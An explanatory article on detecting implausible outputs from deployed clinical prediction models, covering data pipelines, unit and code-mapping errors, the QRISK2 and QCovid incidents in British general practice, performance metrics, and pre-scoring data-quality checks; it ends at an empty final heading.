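# How hospitals and regulators detect implausible outputs from deployed clinical prediction models

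## Clinical prediction models and what makes an output implausible

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning model that uses the data in a patient's record to estimate how likely that patient is to have an event such as sepsis, a heart attack or an unplanned return to the hospital. Some are regression formulas, such as QRISK2 for heart disease and QCovid for severe Covid-19, both of which British doctors have used. Others combine large numbers of decision trees. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-record company Epic, is widely used in hospitals. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Version 2 of the model uses 66 variables to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model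 of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). It was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025, according to a figure from Epic reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Five parties are involved in producing, using or overseeing such a score. The developer builds the model and tests it on past patients. The vendor of the electronic health record (EHR) supplies the patient database that the model takes its inputs from; for the sepsis model, Epic is both developer and vendor. The hospital decides whether to switch the model on, connects it to local data and chooses the score at which staff get an alert. The clinician sees the alert and decides what to do. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversees models that count as medical devices.

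### From the record to the screen

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward. A nurse has just measured her temperature, and her blood sample is still in the laboratory.

Before a model can score a patient, software has to extract the patient's data from the record. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examines this step for a model run at the University of Michigan to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in the hospital. The developers had built the model on a research database, which typically received entries between a day and a week after staff made them. That delay is too long for a live model, so the team built a second pipeline with a delay of under eight hours. Nurses may take until the end of an eight-hour shift to enter a non-urgent reading, so a patient's temperature may exist only on paper when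 the model runs. The live pipeline did not run on 10 of 356 days.

The next step is code mapping, which uses a table to link entries in the record to the variables a model expects. At Amsterdam UMC, Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, had a contractor translate the records of two hospital sites into LOINC and SNOMED CT, two international code systems, before a model could estimate the risk of admission or death for cardiology outpatients. Mistakes at this step are easy to make and hard to see. In Michigan, both pipelines received the same information about a patient's location but turned it into different codes. Simple rule-based alerts also depend on code lists. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of false or missed alerts, and a common cause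 was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that even a correct code can mislead, because two laboratories can report a test under the same name and unit while measuring it by different methods, and a model trained on one method may do worse on the other.

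When a patient's blood result is missing, the software often inserts a default value. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested intensive-care models that filled gaps with the patient's latest reading or, if there was none, a value from the normal range. Selder and colleagues left gaps unfilled so that the absence of a test could count as information. However, a normal default makes an untested patient look healthy, and a model that has learned from gaps will treat a broken laboratory feed as if doctors had decided not to test.

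Live data also have more gaps than the data developers train models on. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (2026) found that booking and preassessment data at a British hospital trust were 85–95% complete in past records but only 45–55% complete in live use. Some of those blanks were not errors, because an empty diagnosis field can mean either that the patient doesn't have the disease or that nobody has entered it yet. Epic recommends discarding its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if there is no blood count, because they vary too much. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases fell within that period.

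The model then turns the inputs into a score, and the hospital sets the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Epic suggested 25 as a starting threshold for the sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found that flagging 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get a great many alerts or very few. Many hospitals also let staff mute repeat alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the model's ability to tell septic patients from others fell almost to chance. They suspect that muting after early false alarms had blocked later alerts that mattered.

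Ötles and colleagues measured how much the data pipeline affects a model's scores by sending the same patients through both Michigan pipelines. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Most mismatches had little effect on the scores, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 of 26,864 hospital stays, the scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outages accounted for most of these large differences, as 41 of the 46 stays included many days on which the live pipeline was down.

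That example involves one model at one hospital, but *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports similar results from a trial of 12 models on live data. Most ranked patients somewhat less well than they had on past data, and imperfect mappings were among the suspected causes. Such evidence is scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development. They included 18, few of which were about direct monitoring in live use.

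### Four kinds of implausible output

An output is implausible when it conflicts with medical knowledge, with the patient's known facts or with what the patient population could produce. Domain logic is the body of medical and physical facts that any correct output must respect, and a plausibility rule is an explicit test of an input or output against it, such as an allowed range. Implausible outputs come in four kinds, here with invented examples:

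- An impossible value: the model returns a 130% risk of death.
- A contradiction of the patient's facts: a man whose appendix a surgeon removed in 1998 gets a high risk of appendicitis.
- A wrong-way score: a patient's blood pressure collapses and her predicted risk of death goes down.
- An impossible total: sepsis alerts double overnight on wards that hold nearly the same patients as the day before.

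Wrong-way scores have occurred in experiments. Pias and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records and tested them on synthetic patients, made by altering real patients' records. One alteration changed scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye, movement and speech responses, with lower scores being worse. One model gave a patient with no movement response a 1% risk of death, but gave 58% to an otherwise identical patient with a somewhat better movement response. These were research models that no hospital relied on, so the result shows that the fault can arise but not how often it occurs in hospitals. Recognizing a wrong-way score also takes medical knowledge. Both high and low blood pressure can be dangerous, for example, so a rising reading can mean either recovery or crisis, depending on the patient.

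Most bad predictions look plausible. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) describes a patient whom every tested model missed. The patient's predicted risk of death never rose above 18%, which is not an odd-looking figure. The models relied on laboratory values, which did not clearly show the patient's decline.

Other predictions look odd but are right. Wong and colleagues found that when the sepsis model was correct, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Bedside staff may well think such an alert is mistaken, but it is the kind the hospital most wants. A rule strict enough to block every surprising score would block these alerts too.

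A hospital has to know which type of bad output it is looking for, because each type requires different evidence. A rule can catch an impossible value from the score alone. Catching a contradiction also requires the relevant entry in the patient's record. Catching a wrong-way score requires a comparison with either the patient's earlier score or a second run of the model with one input made worse. An impossible total appears only in counts across many patients, since each alert may look reasonable by itself even when the number of alerts has doubled. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar line between isolated errors, which stand out as single outliers, and sustained errors, which typically take a stream of cases to detect. To catch a prediction that is plausible but wrong, the hospital has to wait and see what happens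 to the patient.

Software can move a fault from one group to another as it processes the data. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting glucose in millimoles per liter instead of milligrams per deciliter, and nobody updates the mapping. A diabetic patient's high reading of 180 now arrives as 10, which in the old unit would mean she was near death. Her score jumps, and anyone who looks at her chart can see the contradiction. But if a data check rejects the 10 and substitutes a default value of 100, she appears healthy, her score is ordinary, and no test of the output will detect the error.

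### Measuring how good a model is

Tuttle and colleagues studied the sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals during a silent deployment, in which it ran on live patients without showing its output to clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays. The table below shows the counts at a threshold of 25. Those in the "no sepsis" column are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

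| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert before onset | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged: 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have the event: 650 of about 4,480, or 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one. Both change when the hospital moves the threshold. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is, so a larger share of the same model's alerts will be false on a ward where sepsis is rare. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the sepsis model classified about 87% of stays correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would have classified 97% correctly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives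 the same warning about accuracy for rare conditions in general.

Discrimination is how well scores rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the analysts counted. In Boston it was 0.86 when each stay was counted once, by its highest score, using only the eight hours before onset for septic patients. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the scores hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians see them, AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.86 per prediction over a four-hour horizon, with versions of the model that each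 site had tuned to its own patients.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the event. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every prediction from a well-calibrated model by ten would make the risks far too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

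In live use, the Michigan model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.767, but its scores were much too high to read as probabilities. The team used each patient's highest daily risk as the score. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none), was 0.189, where zero is perfect. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems generous because only 0.7% of stays ended in infection, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007.

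These measures also move over time. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. An influx of older patients changes the inputs, and the formula may still hold; a new treatment guideline can change the relation itself, and then the formula is out of date. Drift is easy to confuse with a faulty data path, so the Michigan team separated the two by extracting the live year's data a second time, through the old research pipeline:

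| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research pipeline | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research pipeline | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two differ only in pipeline. Discrimination improved slightly with time and fell by 0.016 with the change of pipeline, a drop that could be due to chance. Almost all of the worsening in calibration came with time, in a year when the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and on which wards. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

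All of these figures are averages, which can hide a group of patients for whom the model does not work. In Boston, the sepsis model flagged 62% of cases overall but only 35% (19 of 54) of those in patients under 34. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Even if the model had missed all 54, overall sensitivity would have fallen only from 62% to 60%, too small a change to stand out in a monthly report. AUROC within the under-34 group did not reveal the problem either. At 0.87, it was slightly better than the figure for all patients, because the model ranked young patients well even though their scores were mostly too low to reach the threshold used for everyone.

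## Two failures in British general practice: QRISK2 and QCovid

QRISK2, between 2009 and 2016, and QCovid, in February 2021, gave wrong risk scores to large numbers of British patients. The errors came from the software around the formulas, not the formulas themselves. The software supplied wrong inputs because it misread codes in patients' records or filled gaps with substitute values.

### QRISK2 in the SystmOne record system

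QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Britain's family doctors, called general practitioners (GPs), use it to decide which patients to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. The company ClinRisk developed the calculator, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system that about 2,600 practices used in 2016. GPs could type a patient's details into the calculator or let SystmOne fill them in from the patient's record.

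The automatic calculation of QRISK2 scores in SystmOne was faulty. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool was missing some clinical codes before TPP built it into SystmOne. TPP then made mistakes mapping between two versions of the Read codes, a British system for recording diagnoses and treatments. QRISK2 used version 2, and SystmOne used a later version called CTV3. A recorded diagnosis would not count toward the calculated risk if its code was missing or lost in the mapping.

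In June 2016, NHS England sent practices a letter, *In full*, in which David Geddes wrote that scores might have been wrong since 2009. GPs who had cleared the form and entered all the data themselves had received correct scores, as had users of the online version. Running the same patients through both calculators would therefore have exposed the fault.

According to NHS England, TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The GP magazine Pulse, which broke the story, mentioned no earlier complaint from a GP about odd scores. But in its article *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool in May. If they were right, someone doubted the scores well before April.

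GPs learned the size of the error on 29 April, when they received lists of patients whose risk might be wrong. But the calculator stayed on until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, directed TPP to disable it. TPP told Pulse that it had responded "immediately". The MHRA said it would look into whether the tool should have remained active for so long, but it gave no reason for the delay when it announced the results of its investigation on 9 June (MHRA, 2016). TPP kept describing the calculator as an "advisory tool", which may be why it thought a warning was enough.

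The government reacted more sharply than the regulator. Digital Health's *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016) reported that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had told health service bodies to pause negotiations over new contracts with TPP. Meanwhile, TPP built new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the Health and Social Care Information Centre (later renamed NHS Digital). TPP said the repaired tool had passed an external validation, and GPs got it back in June.

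### Which patients had to be reviewed

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. This seems to be the number of records to review rather than the number of wrong scores, because Geddes also said an average practice might need to review 100 patients. Grant Ingrams, deputy chair of a national GP committee on IT, told Pulse that the fault affected everyone with a QRISK score. The number of slightly wrong scores could therefore have been much larger.

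Two of NHS England's clinical directors set the order in which practices should review patients:

1. Patients not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more. This group also included untreated patients with an old score below 20% who had a condition that calls for statins whatever the score.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
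3. Patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with high blood pressure, but not on drugs for it, whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for England, recommends offering statins to people with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes don't work or aren't suitable. For people with mildly raised blood pressure, it recommended drugs at a risk above 20%. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, and a small gap usually doesn't affect treatment. A patient with a true risk of 30% qualifies for a statin whether the screen shows 27% or 33%, but a patient with a true risk of 11% doesn't qualify if it shows 9%. NICE had lowered its statin threshold from 20% to 10% in 2014, so an error in a score near 10% that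 made no difference to treatment in 2013 could deprive a patient of a statin in 2015.

GPs could not work out from the new scores exactly what the old ones should have been. SystmOne calculated the new scores from current data, so part of any change could come from age or a new illness. Patients in the third group were harder to reassess because statins had lowered their cholesterol, and nobody could say whether they would have scored above 10% without the drug. In the letter, Geddes advised GPs to explain this uncertainty to these patients and let them choose whether to stay on statins or try stopping.

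That summer, Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reported that about half of the practices involved had not yet opened their lists of affected patients. In March 2017, NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, and gave them until 31 October to start any treatment that patients needed. The cleanup thus ended about 18 months after TPP identified the error. The MHRA had called the overall risk to patients low but did not estimate how many had missed a statin or taken one needlessly.

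The incident has also made suppliers wary of building in a better calculator, QRISK3, which came out in 2018. In *QRISK3 calculator*, Ardens, a company that makes templates for GP record systems, cites the 2016 failure as a reason not to build an integrated version. GPs who want a QRISK3 score must enter 22 items on a website, according to Pulse's September 2025 article *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. In 2023/24, 92% of scores still came from QRISK2. Entering data by hand avoids mapping errors but introduces copying errors, which Ardens warns its users about.

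### QCovid and the shielding list

A team led by the University of Oxford developed QCovid, which estimates an adult's risk of catching Covid-19 and then dying of it or needing hospital care. In February 2021 NHS Digital ran it on centrally held records to find people to add to England's Shielded Patient List. People on the list were advised to shield, which meant staying at home as much as possible, and were vaccinated earlier. According to Pulse's *GPs told to prioritise an extra 800,000 new shielding patients*, the run would add 1.7 million people, 820,000 of whom would get priority for a vaccine.

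NHS Digital added patients directly, without a GP checking the names first. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk*, a letter to practices, explained that this would save time and spare GPs the work. It also said that the Office for National Statistics had validated the model on independent data, with an excellent result on Harrell's C, a measure of discrimination similar to AUROC. This was good evidence for the formula, but it did not show that the live inputs were correct. A code list that NHS Digital (2021) published for the run had more codes than the one the researchers had used to develop the model.

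Many records also had gaps. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* lists the default values used to fill them. A patient with no recorded weight got a body mass index (BMI) of 31, which counts as obese. A missing ethnicity or sex was replaced with the one that had the highest risk. Only a missing postcode got an average value, for the deprivation of the patient's area. In Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, NHS Digital said that about 430,000 patients had at least one default and that the model treated those with no recorded ethnicity as if they were Black. The model therefore scored a slim white woman whose record lacked both weight and ethnicity as an obese Black woman.

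The figure of 430,000 includes people who were correctly told to shield. Some really were obese or Black, and others would have crossed the threshold with complete data. NHS Digital thought it "highly unlikely" that a single default had put anyone on the list.

### How patients and GPs found the diabetes error

Past gestational diabetes (high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and often goes away after the birth) caused a separate problem. Patients could notice the error before their GPs did, because shielding letters could arrive several days before a flag appeared in the GP's system. On 18 February, a 38-year-old healthcare worker asked on the parents' forum Mumsnet why she had been sent a letter. The only cause she could think of was gestational diabetes years before (theviewfromhalfwaydown, 2021, *Just received a shielding letter but no one knows why!!*).

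The next day, GPs noticed that patients were being added to the shielding list because of a history of gestational diabetes. In Pulse's *History of gestational diabetes prompting patients to shield under new algorithm*, Gavin Jamie, a GP in Swindon, said that this was the reason for roughly 20% of his practice's new shielding patients. At a practice in York, about 100 of the almost 500 new shielding patients had either gestational diabetes or no obvious reason to be on the list. NHS Digital replied that Oxford had confirmed that the result was correct.

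NHS Digital partly retreated two days later. According to Pulse's *QCovid tool ‘to be reviewed’ after healthy women were told to shield*, it maintained that the model had rightly flagged many of these women but acknowledged that the model had counted some cases of gestational diabetes as diabetes. It had not explained exactly how this happened. One possible explanation is that the diabetes codes in OpenCodelists' *QCovid codelists* include one for diabetes in a mother complicating childbirth.

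In a comment under Pulse's *GPs can remove some patients with previous gestational diabetes from shielding list*, Jamie explained why the mistake especially affected young women. The Chief Medical Officer had set two thresholds, an absolute risk of 0.5% and a risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. A healthy young woman's risk of dying of Covid was so small that a false diagnosis of diabetes could multiply it many times and still leave it very small. When one woman in the Mumsnet thread, who had a very high BMI, added type 2 diabetes to her details in an online calculator, her risk of death rose about eightfold, from 1 in 43,478 to 1 in 5,128, or 0.02%.

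NHS Digital then let GPs remove women who asked, if they had a BMI between 16 and 41, a recent blood test that ruled out diabetes and no other significant condition. Jamie pointed out that software could have applied these precise criteria automatically. It is unclear how many women the error affected. Pulse's *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid* reported 275,000 people under 40 among the additions, but no figures by medical condition were available.

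Pulse reported that some women were put on the shielding list because staff had coded them as having Down's syndrome when it was the fetus they were carrying that had the condition. Pulse later described this as a QCovid coding error, but NHS Digital's account suggests otherwise. Down's syndrome was already a reason for shielding under the older rules, and NHS Digital had left people with that code out of the QCovid run, partly because of "a known coding issue", though it missed another coding problem.

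The project had also foreseen the general danger. *QCovid algorithm* (2022), a transparency record from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) and NHS Digital, quotes the project's hazard log, which lists foreseeable ways patients could be harmed. One entry is that poor coding could lead the model to misidentify someone as high-risk. The record also states that the documented hazards "haven't occurred". That is hard to accept for the national run of February 2021, although the record mostly concerns a version of QCovid in which clinicians type in the data.

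### Was it right to err on the side of caution?

NHS Digital defended the defaults as a deliberate choice. Filling the gaps with low-risk values could have left vulnerable people off the list and delayed their vaccines. The health department had taken clinical advice and preferred to overestimate risk. The letter to GPs had announced the defaults in advance, each patient's record showed whether the model had used a default, and GPs could take anyone off the list.

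Simon Hodes, a GP in Watford, told Pulse that inaccurate central lists were causing anxiety for patients and "more chaos for grassroots GPs". Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, said that the rework had taken her practice many hours and still left problems unsolved. Another reader, commenting under one of Pulse's reports, went too far in arguing that an underestimate would have caused no distress or disruption at all, since it could have delayed a vaccine for someone who badly needed it.

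The precautionary argument is strong for vaccination, where wrongly including someone meant giving one dose early. It is much weaker for shielding, which could keep a healthy person away from work for weeks. NHS Digital used one score and one pair of thresholds for both decisions, so a default that was sensible for vaccination was also applied to shielding.

### Why a range check would have missed these errors

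There is no report of a QRISK2 or QCovid score outside 0% to 100%. A heart risk of 9% is an ordinary figure even if the correct one is 11%, and so is a Covid risk of 0.02%. A narrower range would not have revealed the errors, because many patients do have those risks.

NHS Digital did apply a range rule to one input. It treated any BMI below 15 or above 47 as a likely mistake and replaced it with the nearer limit. If a mistyped weight had produced a BMI of 70, the model would have received 47, which is possible but still badly wrong for a patient of normal weight. The default of 31 also passed the rule, since it is exactly halfway between the two limits.

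QCovid's errors were much easier to see than QRISK2's. No GP can tell by looking at a patient that her ten-year risk is 11% rather than 9%, and the QRISK2 scores came up one consultation at a time over seven years. QCovid's mistakes reached many healthy women in the same week, in letters that contradicted what they and their doctors knew about their health. GPs could also see the new names together on a list, which made it easy to notice that one in five had the same harmless-looking diagnosis.

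## Checking the data before a score is shown

The wrong QRISK2 and QCovid scores looked ordinary because the errors were in the inputs. Before a model runs, software can check each value's format, unit, size and age, whether the value agrees with the rest of the record, and how many inputs are missing. These checks work even if the vendor keeps the model's formula secret, and they can stop a bad score before a clinician acts on it.

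### The Kahn scheme

Many of these checks come from research networks, which have to clean the records they pool from different hospitals. In 2016 Kahn and colleagues sorted such checks into three categories that are now in common use. Conformance means that data follow the agreed format and structure. For example, a date has the right layout, a test result belongs to a patient who exists, and a stored BMI matches the stored height and weight. Completeness means that the values are present. Plausibility means that they are believable, either at a single moment (a pulse of 700 is not) or over time (a 20 cm drop in an adult's height within a year is not). The scheme also separates verification, which tests data against what an organization already knows, from validation, which tests them against an outside source such as a cancer registry. Checks on a live model's data have to rely mostly on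 verification, because there is rarely time to compare the data with an outside source.

The three categories leave out the age of the data. A potassium result from last week can be as well formatted and believable as one from this morning. *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance* (2024) describes a project that applied the scheme to nursing-home records and added timeliness as a separate category.

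*A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* sorted 11,026 checks from six organizations by Kahn category. About half tested plausibility at a single moment, 18% tested formats and permitted values, and 13% tested completeness at a single moment. The remaining checks, about a fifth, included all those on how a value changes over time.

### Turning the scheme into rules

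The research network OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) makes a free program, the Data Quality Dashboard, that applies the Kahn scheme to any database in the network's shared format. Its programmers wrote templates with blanks instead of thousands of separate rules. One template counts the records in a given table where a given field is below a given limit. Filling the blanks with the patient table, year of birth and 1850 catches impossible birth years, and filling them with the drug table, days of supply and 0 catches prescriptions with a negative number of days' supply. Version 1 had 20 templates. By April 2024 there were 26, which expanded into more than 4,000 checks (Sadowski, 2024, *Introduction to the OHDSI DataQualityDashboard*).

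Another template counts the results whose unit is not on OHDSI's list of plausible units for that type of measurement. The published query skips results with no recorded unit and doesn't check whether a unit is the one a particular model requires. Micromoles per liter is a plausible unit for many blood tests, so a result in micromoles passes even if the model requires milligrams. A hospital therefore has to add its own rule for each model input.

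The Dashboard was built to judge whole databases. *Increasing trust in real-world evidence through evaluation of observational data quality* describes how users set a decision threshold for each check, such as the share of bad records they will accept. A researcher can tolerate one impossible birth year in a thousand, but the patient with that birth year still gets a bad score. Before a live model runs, the same check has to work on a single patient's data, and someone has to decide what happens if the data fail. A check's limits can also be wrong, and OHDSI has had to correct some of its lower limits because good data were failing them.

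### A creatinine of 88 and a weight of 154

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests the kidneys are failing. American laboratories report it in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and many others use micromoles per liter (µmol/L). A normal result of 1.0 mg/dL equals 88 µmol/L.

If a laboratory sends a creatinine result of 88 µmol/L to a model that expects mg/dL, any sensible upper limit, such as 30 mg/dL, will block the value. Every ordinary patient's result will fail in the same way, so staff will soon notice the fault.

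The reverse mistake is more dangerous because the range check can miss it in the patients who most need a correct score. If the model takes creatinine in µmol/L and the laboratory sends it in mg/dL, a healthy patient's value of 1.0 fails a lower limit of 10, but a value of 15 from a patient in severe kidney failure passes. That value is then processed as 15 µmol/L, which is unusually low, when the true figure is about 1,330 µmol/L.

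Suppose a nurse weighs a patient at 154 pounds (70 kg) and types 154 into a field for kilograms. No reasonable range for adult weight will exclude this value, because some adults weigh 154 kg. Checking BMI helps a little. If the patient is 1.70 m tall, the false weight gives a BMI of 53 instead of 24, which is suspicious but possible. If the patient is 1.85 m tall, the BMI is 45, and even QCovid's upper limit of 47 would not catch the error.

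An earlier weight can show that the new entry is wrong. If the patient weighed 70 kg last month, the new entry means a gain of 120%, which no illness can explain. The new figure is also 2.2 times the old one, and there are about 2.2 pounds in a kilogram, so software could suggest that the weight was entered in pounds and ask the nurse to confirm. But a new patient may have no earlier weight, and if the first entry was the wrong one, the check will flag the correct one that follows.

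Dates can be compared in a similar way. *Date Plausibility*, from the children's hospital network PEDSnet, describes a check for events dated before a patient's birth, more than 30 days after death (the default limit) or outside the dates of the visit. PEDSnet's *Data Quality Check Domain* explains that its test for plausible results assumes the units are correct, so a hospital should check the unit first.

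Some bad values pass every check of this kind. Li and Plebani give the example of aspartate aminotransferase, an enzyme that doctors use to look for liver damage. Red blood cells also contain it, so the result can be too high if they burst in the sample tube. The result still has the right name, unit and date, and it may well be within range. A check can catch the error only if the laboratory sends a note on the state of the sample with the result.

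### Old and missing data

Deciding how old is too old depends on the measurement. Blood pressure can change in minutes, while height hardly changes at all. COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, discounts old readings gradually instead of using a cutoff. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, give the formula. The model keeps a patient's latest reading until a new one arrives, and multiplies it by

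2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²t/24)))

where t is the reading's age in hours and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. A fresh reading has a weight of 1. With α at its starting value of 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two.

The model first rescales each variable so that zero means average. Shrinking an old reading toward zero therefore makes the patient look more and more average. That is reasonable if the patient has probably recovered, but it also makes an alarming result look less abnormal over time if nobody repeats the test.

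Missing data caused more trouble than expected for CLL-TIM, a Danish model for patients newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukemia (CLL), a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. The model predicts whether a patient will have a serious infection or need treatment for the leukemia within two years. It combines 28 algorithms and uses 84 variables, which take almost an hour per patient to enter by hand. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team connected the model to a live record system.

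The team began with tables that translated names and units, and tested them by running the model on the same patients' data from both the research database and the live system. If the two risk scores differed, or if the model's explanations for them differed, the team traced the difference to a variable, corrected the table and ran the model on every patient again, until all the outputs matched. This was by far the slowest part of the project.

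Correct mapping could not supply data that the live system did not hold in usable form. Several of the most important inputs were mostly blank:

| Input | Missing in research database | Missing in live system |
|---|---|---|
| Binet stage (how advanced the disease is) | 0% | 72% |
| IGHV mutation status | 21% | 91% |
| β2 microglobulin (a blood protein) | 24% | 36% |
| Chromosome test (FISH) | 0% | 99.5% |
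| Performance status (how active the patient is) | 0.4% | 100% |

Doctors had usually recorded this information, but not in fields that software could read. For the research database, people had entered it into such fields by hand. A comparison like the one in the table doesn't require outcomes, so a hospital can make it before switching a model on. In Denmark, the comparison led to a plan for staff to enter the disease stage and mutation status in structured form.

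Missing data are harder to spot when a blank looks like a real answer. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025), Kim, Schwede and colleagues describe a model they ran at Stanford. It predicts whether a test of more than 200 genes will find a harmful mutation in a patient with a known or suspected blood cancer. They trained it on 3,472 past orders from a research database and connected it to the live record. Although they had mapped the inputs carefully, the live inputs were still distributed differently from the training data. An update to the record system during the study also changed the names of medications.

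One of the model's strongest predictors was a prescription for allopurinol, a drug that protects leukemia and lymphoma patients from a complication of treatment. If an update renamed allopurinol and nobody corrected the mapping, the model would receive "no prescription" for every patient taking it. A missingness check would miss the error, because "no prescription" is a valid entry. The error would be visible only in counts across many patients, where allopurinol would suddenly disappear.

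The Stanford model seems to have performed about as well in live use as on past data, despite the differences in its inputs. Its AUROC was 0.77 in live use and 0.76 on past data. However, the live study was planned for only 100 cases, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial loss of performance from those differences.

### What to do when a check fails

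The simplest response to a missing value is to insert a default. Every patient then gets a score and nobody's work is interrupted, but the score looks as reliable as any other. QCovid's high-risk defaults inflated some patients' scores. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with few recorded data and no obvious signs of sepsis may instead get a low score that falsely reassures staff. Their own model, COMPOSER, fills gaps at the start of a patient's record with the average value.

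CLL-TIM uses defaults more cautiously. Some of its algorithms accept blanks, and others receive the median for a missing laboratory result. Inputs such as mutation status have a separate "unknown" category, but the category helps only if the training data included patients in it. No patient in the training data lacked a Binet stage, and Agius and colleagues think this is why the model did worse when the stage was missing.

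A hospital can also show the score with a warning. CLL-TIM reports a confidence level with each patient's prediction. Of 1,099 patients in the live system, only 25% got a high-confidence prediction. Those predictions had a Matthews correlation coefficient (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for all predictions together. Still, only 58% of patients with a high-confidence prediction of high risk had an infection or treatment within two years. Doctors may also stop reading a warning that appears on three out of four patients.

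The strictest option is to withhold the score when an input is missing. The standard risk index for this leukemia, CLL-IPI, works this way because it requires all five of its inputs. Agius and colleagues could calculate it for just 7 of the 1,099 patients, and for 32 after they filled in two of the inputs with estimates. They take this as an argument for complex models that can handle missing data. Such models do cover more patients, but their predictions are useful only if doctors can trust them, and most of CLL-TIM's predictions were low-confidence.

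Withholding a score also creates a less visible risk, because busy staff who see no score may assume that the patient is fine. Patients with little data in their records, such as those who have just arrived at the hospital, are the most likely to have no score.

A hospital can use different policies for different inputs. Using a default value with a visible flag is probably acceptable for an input that barely changes the score. If one of the inputs that affect the score most has an impossible value, it is safer to withhold the score and tell staff which measurement to repeat.

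### How a model can decline to score an unfamiliar patient

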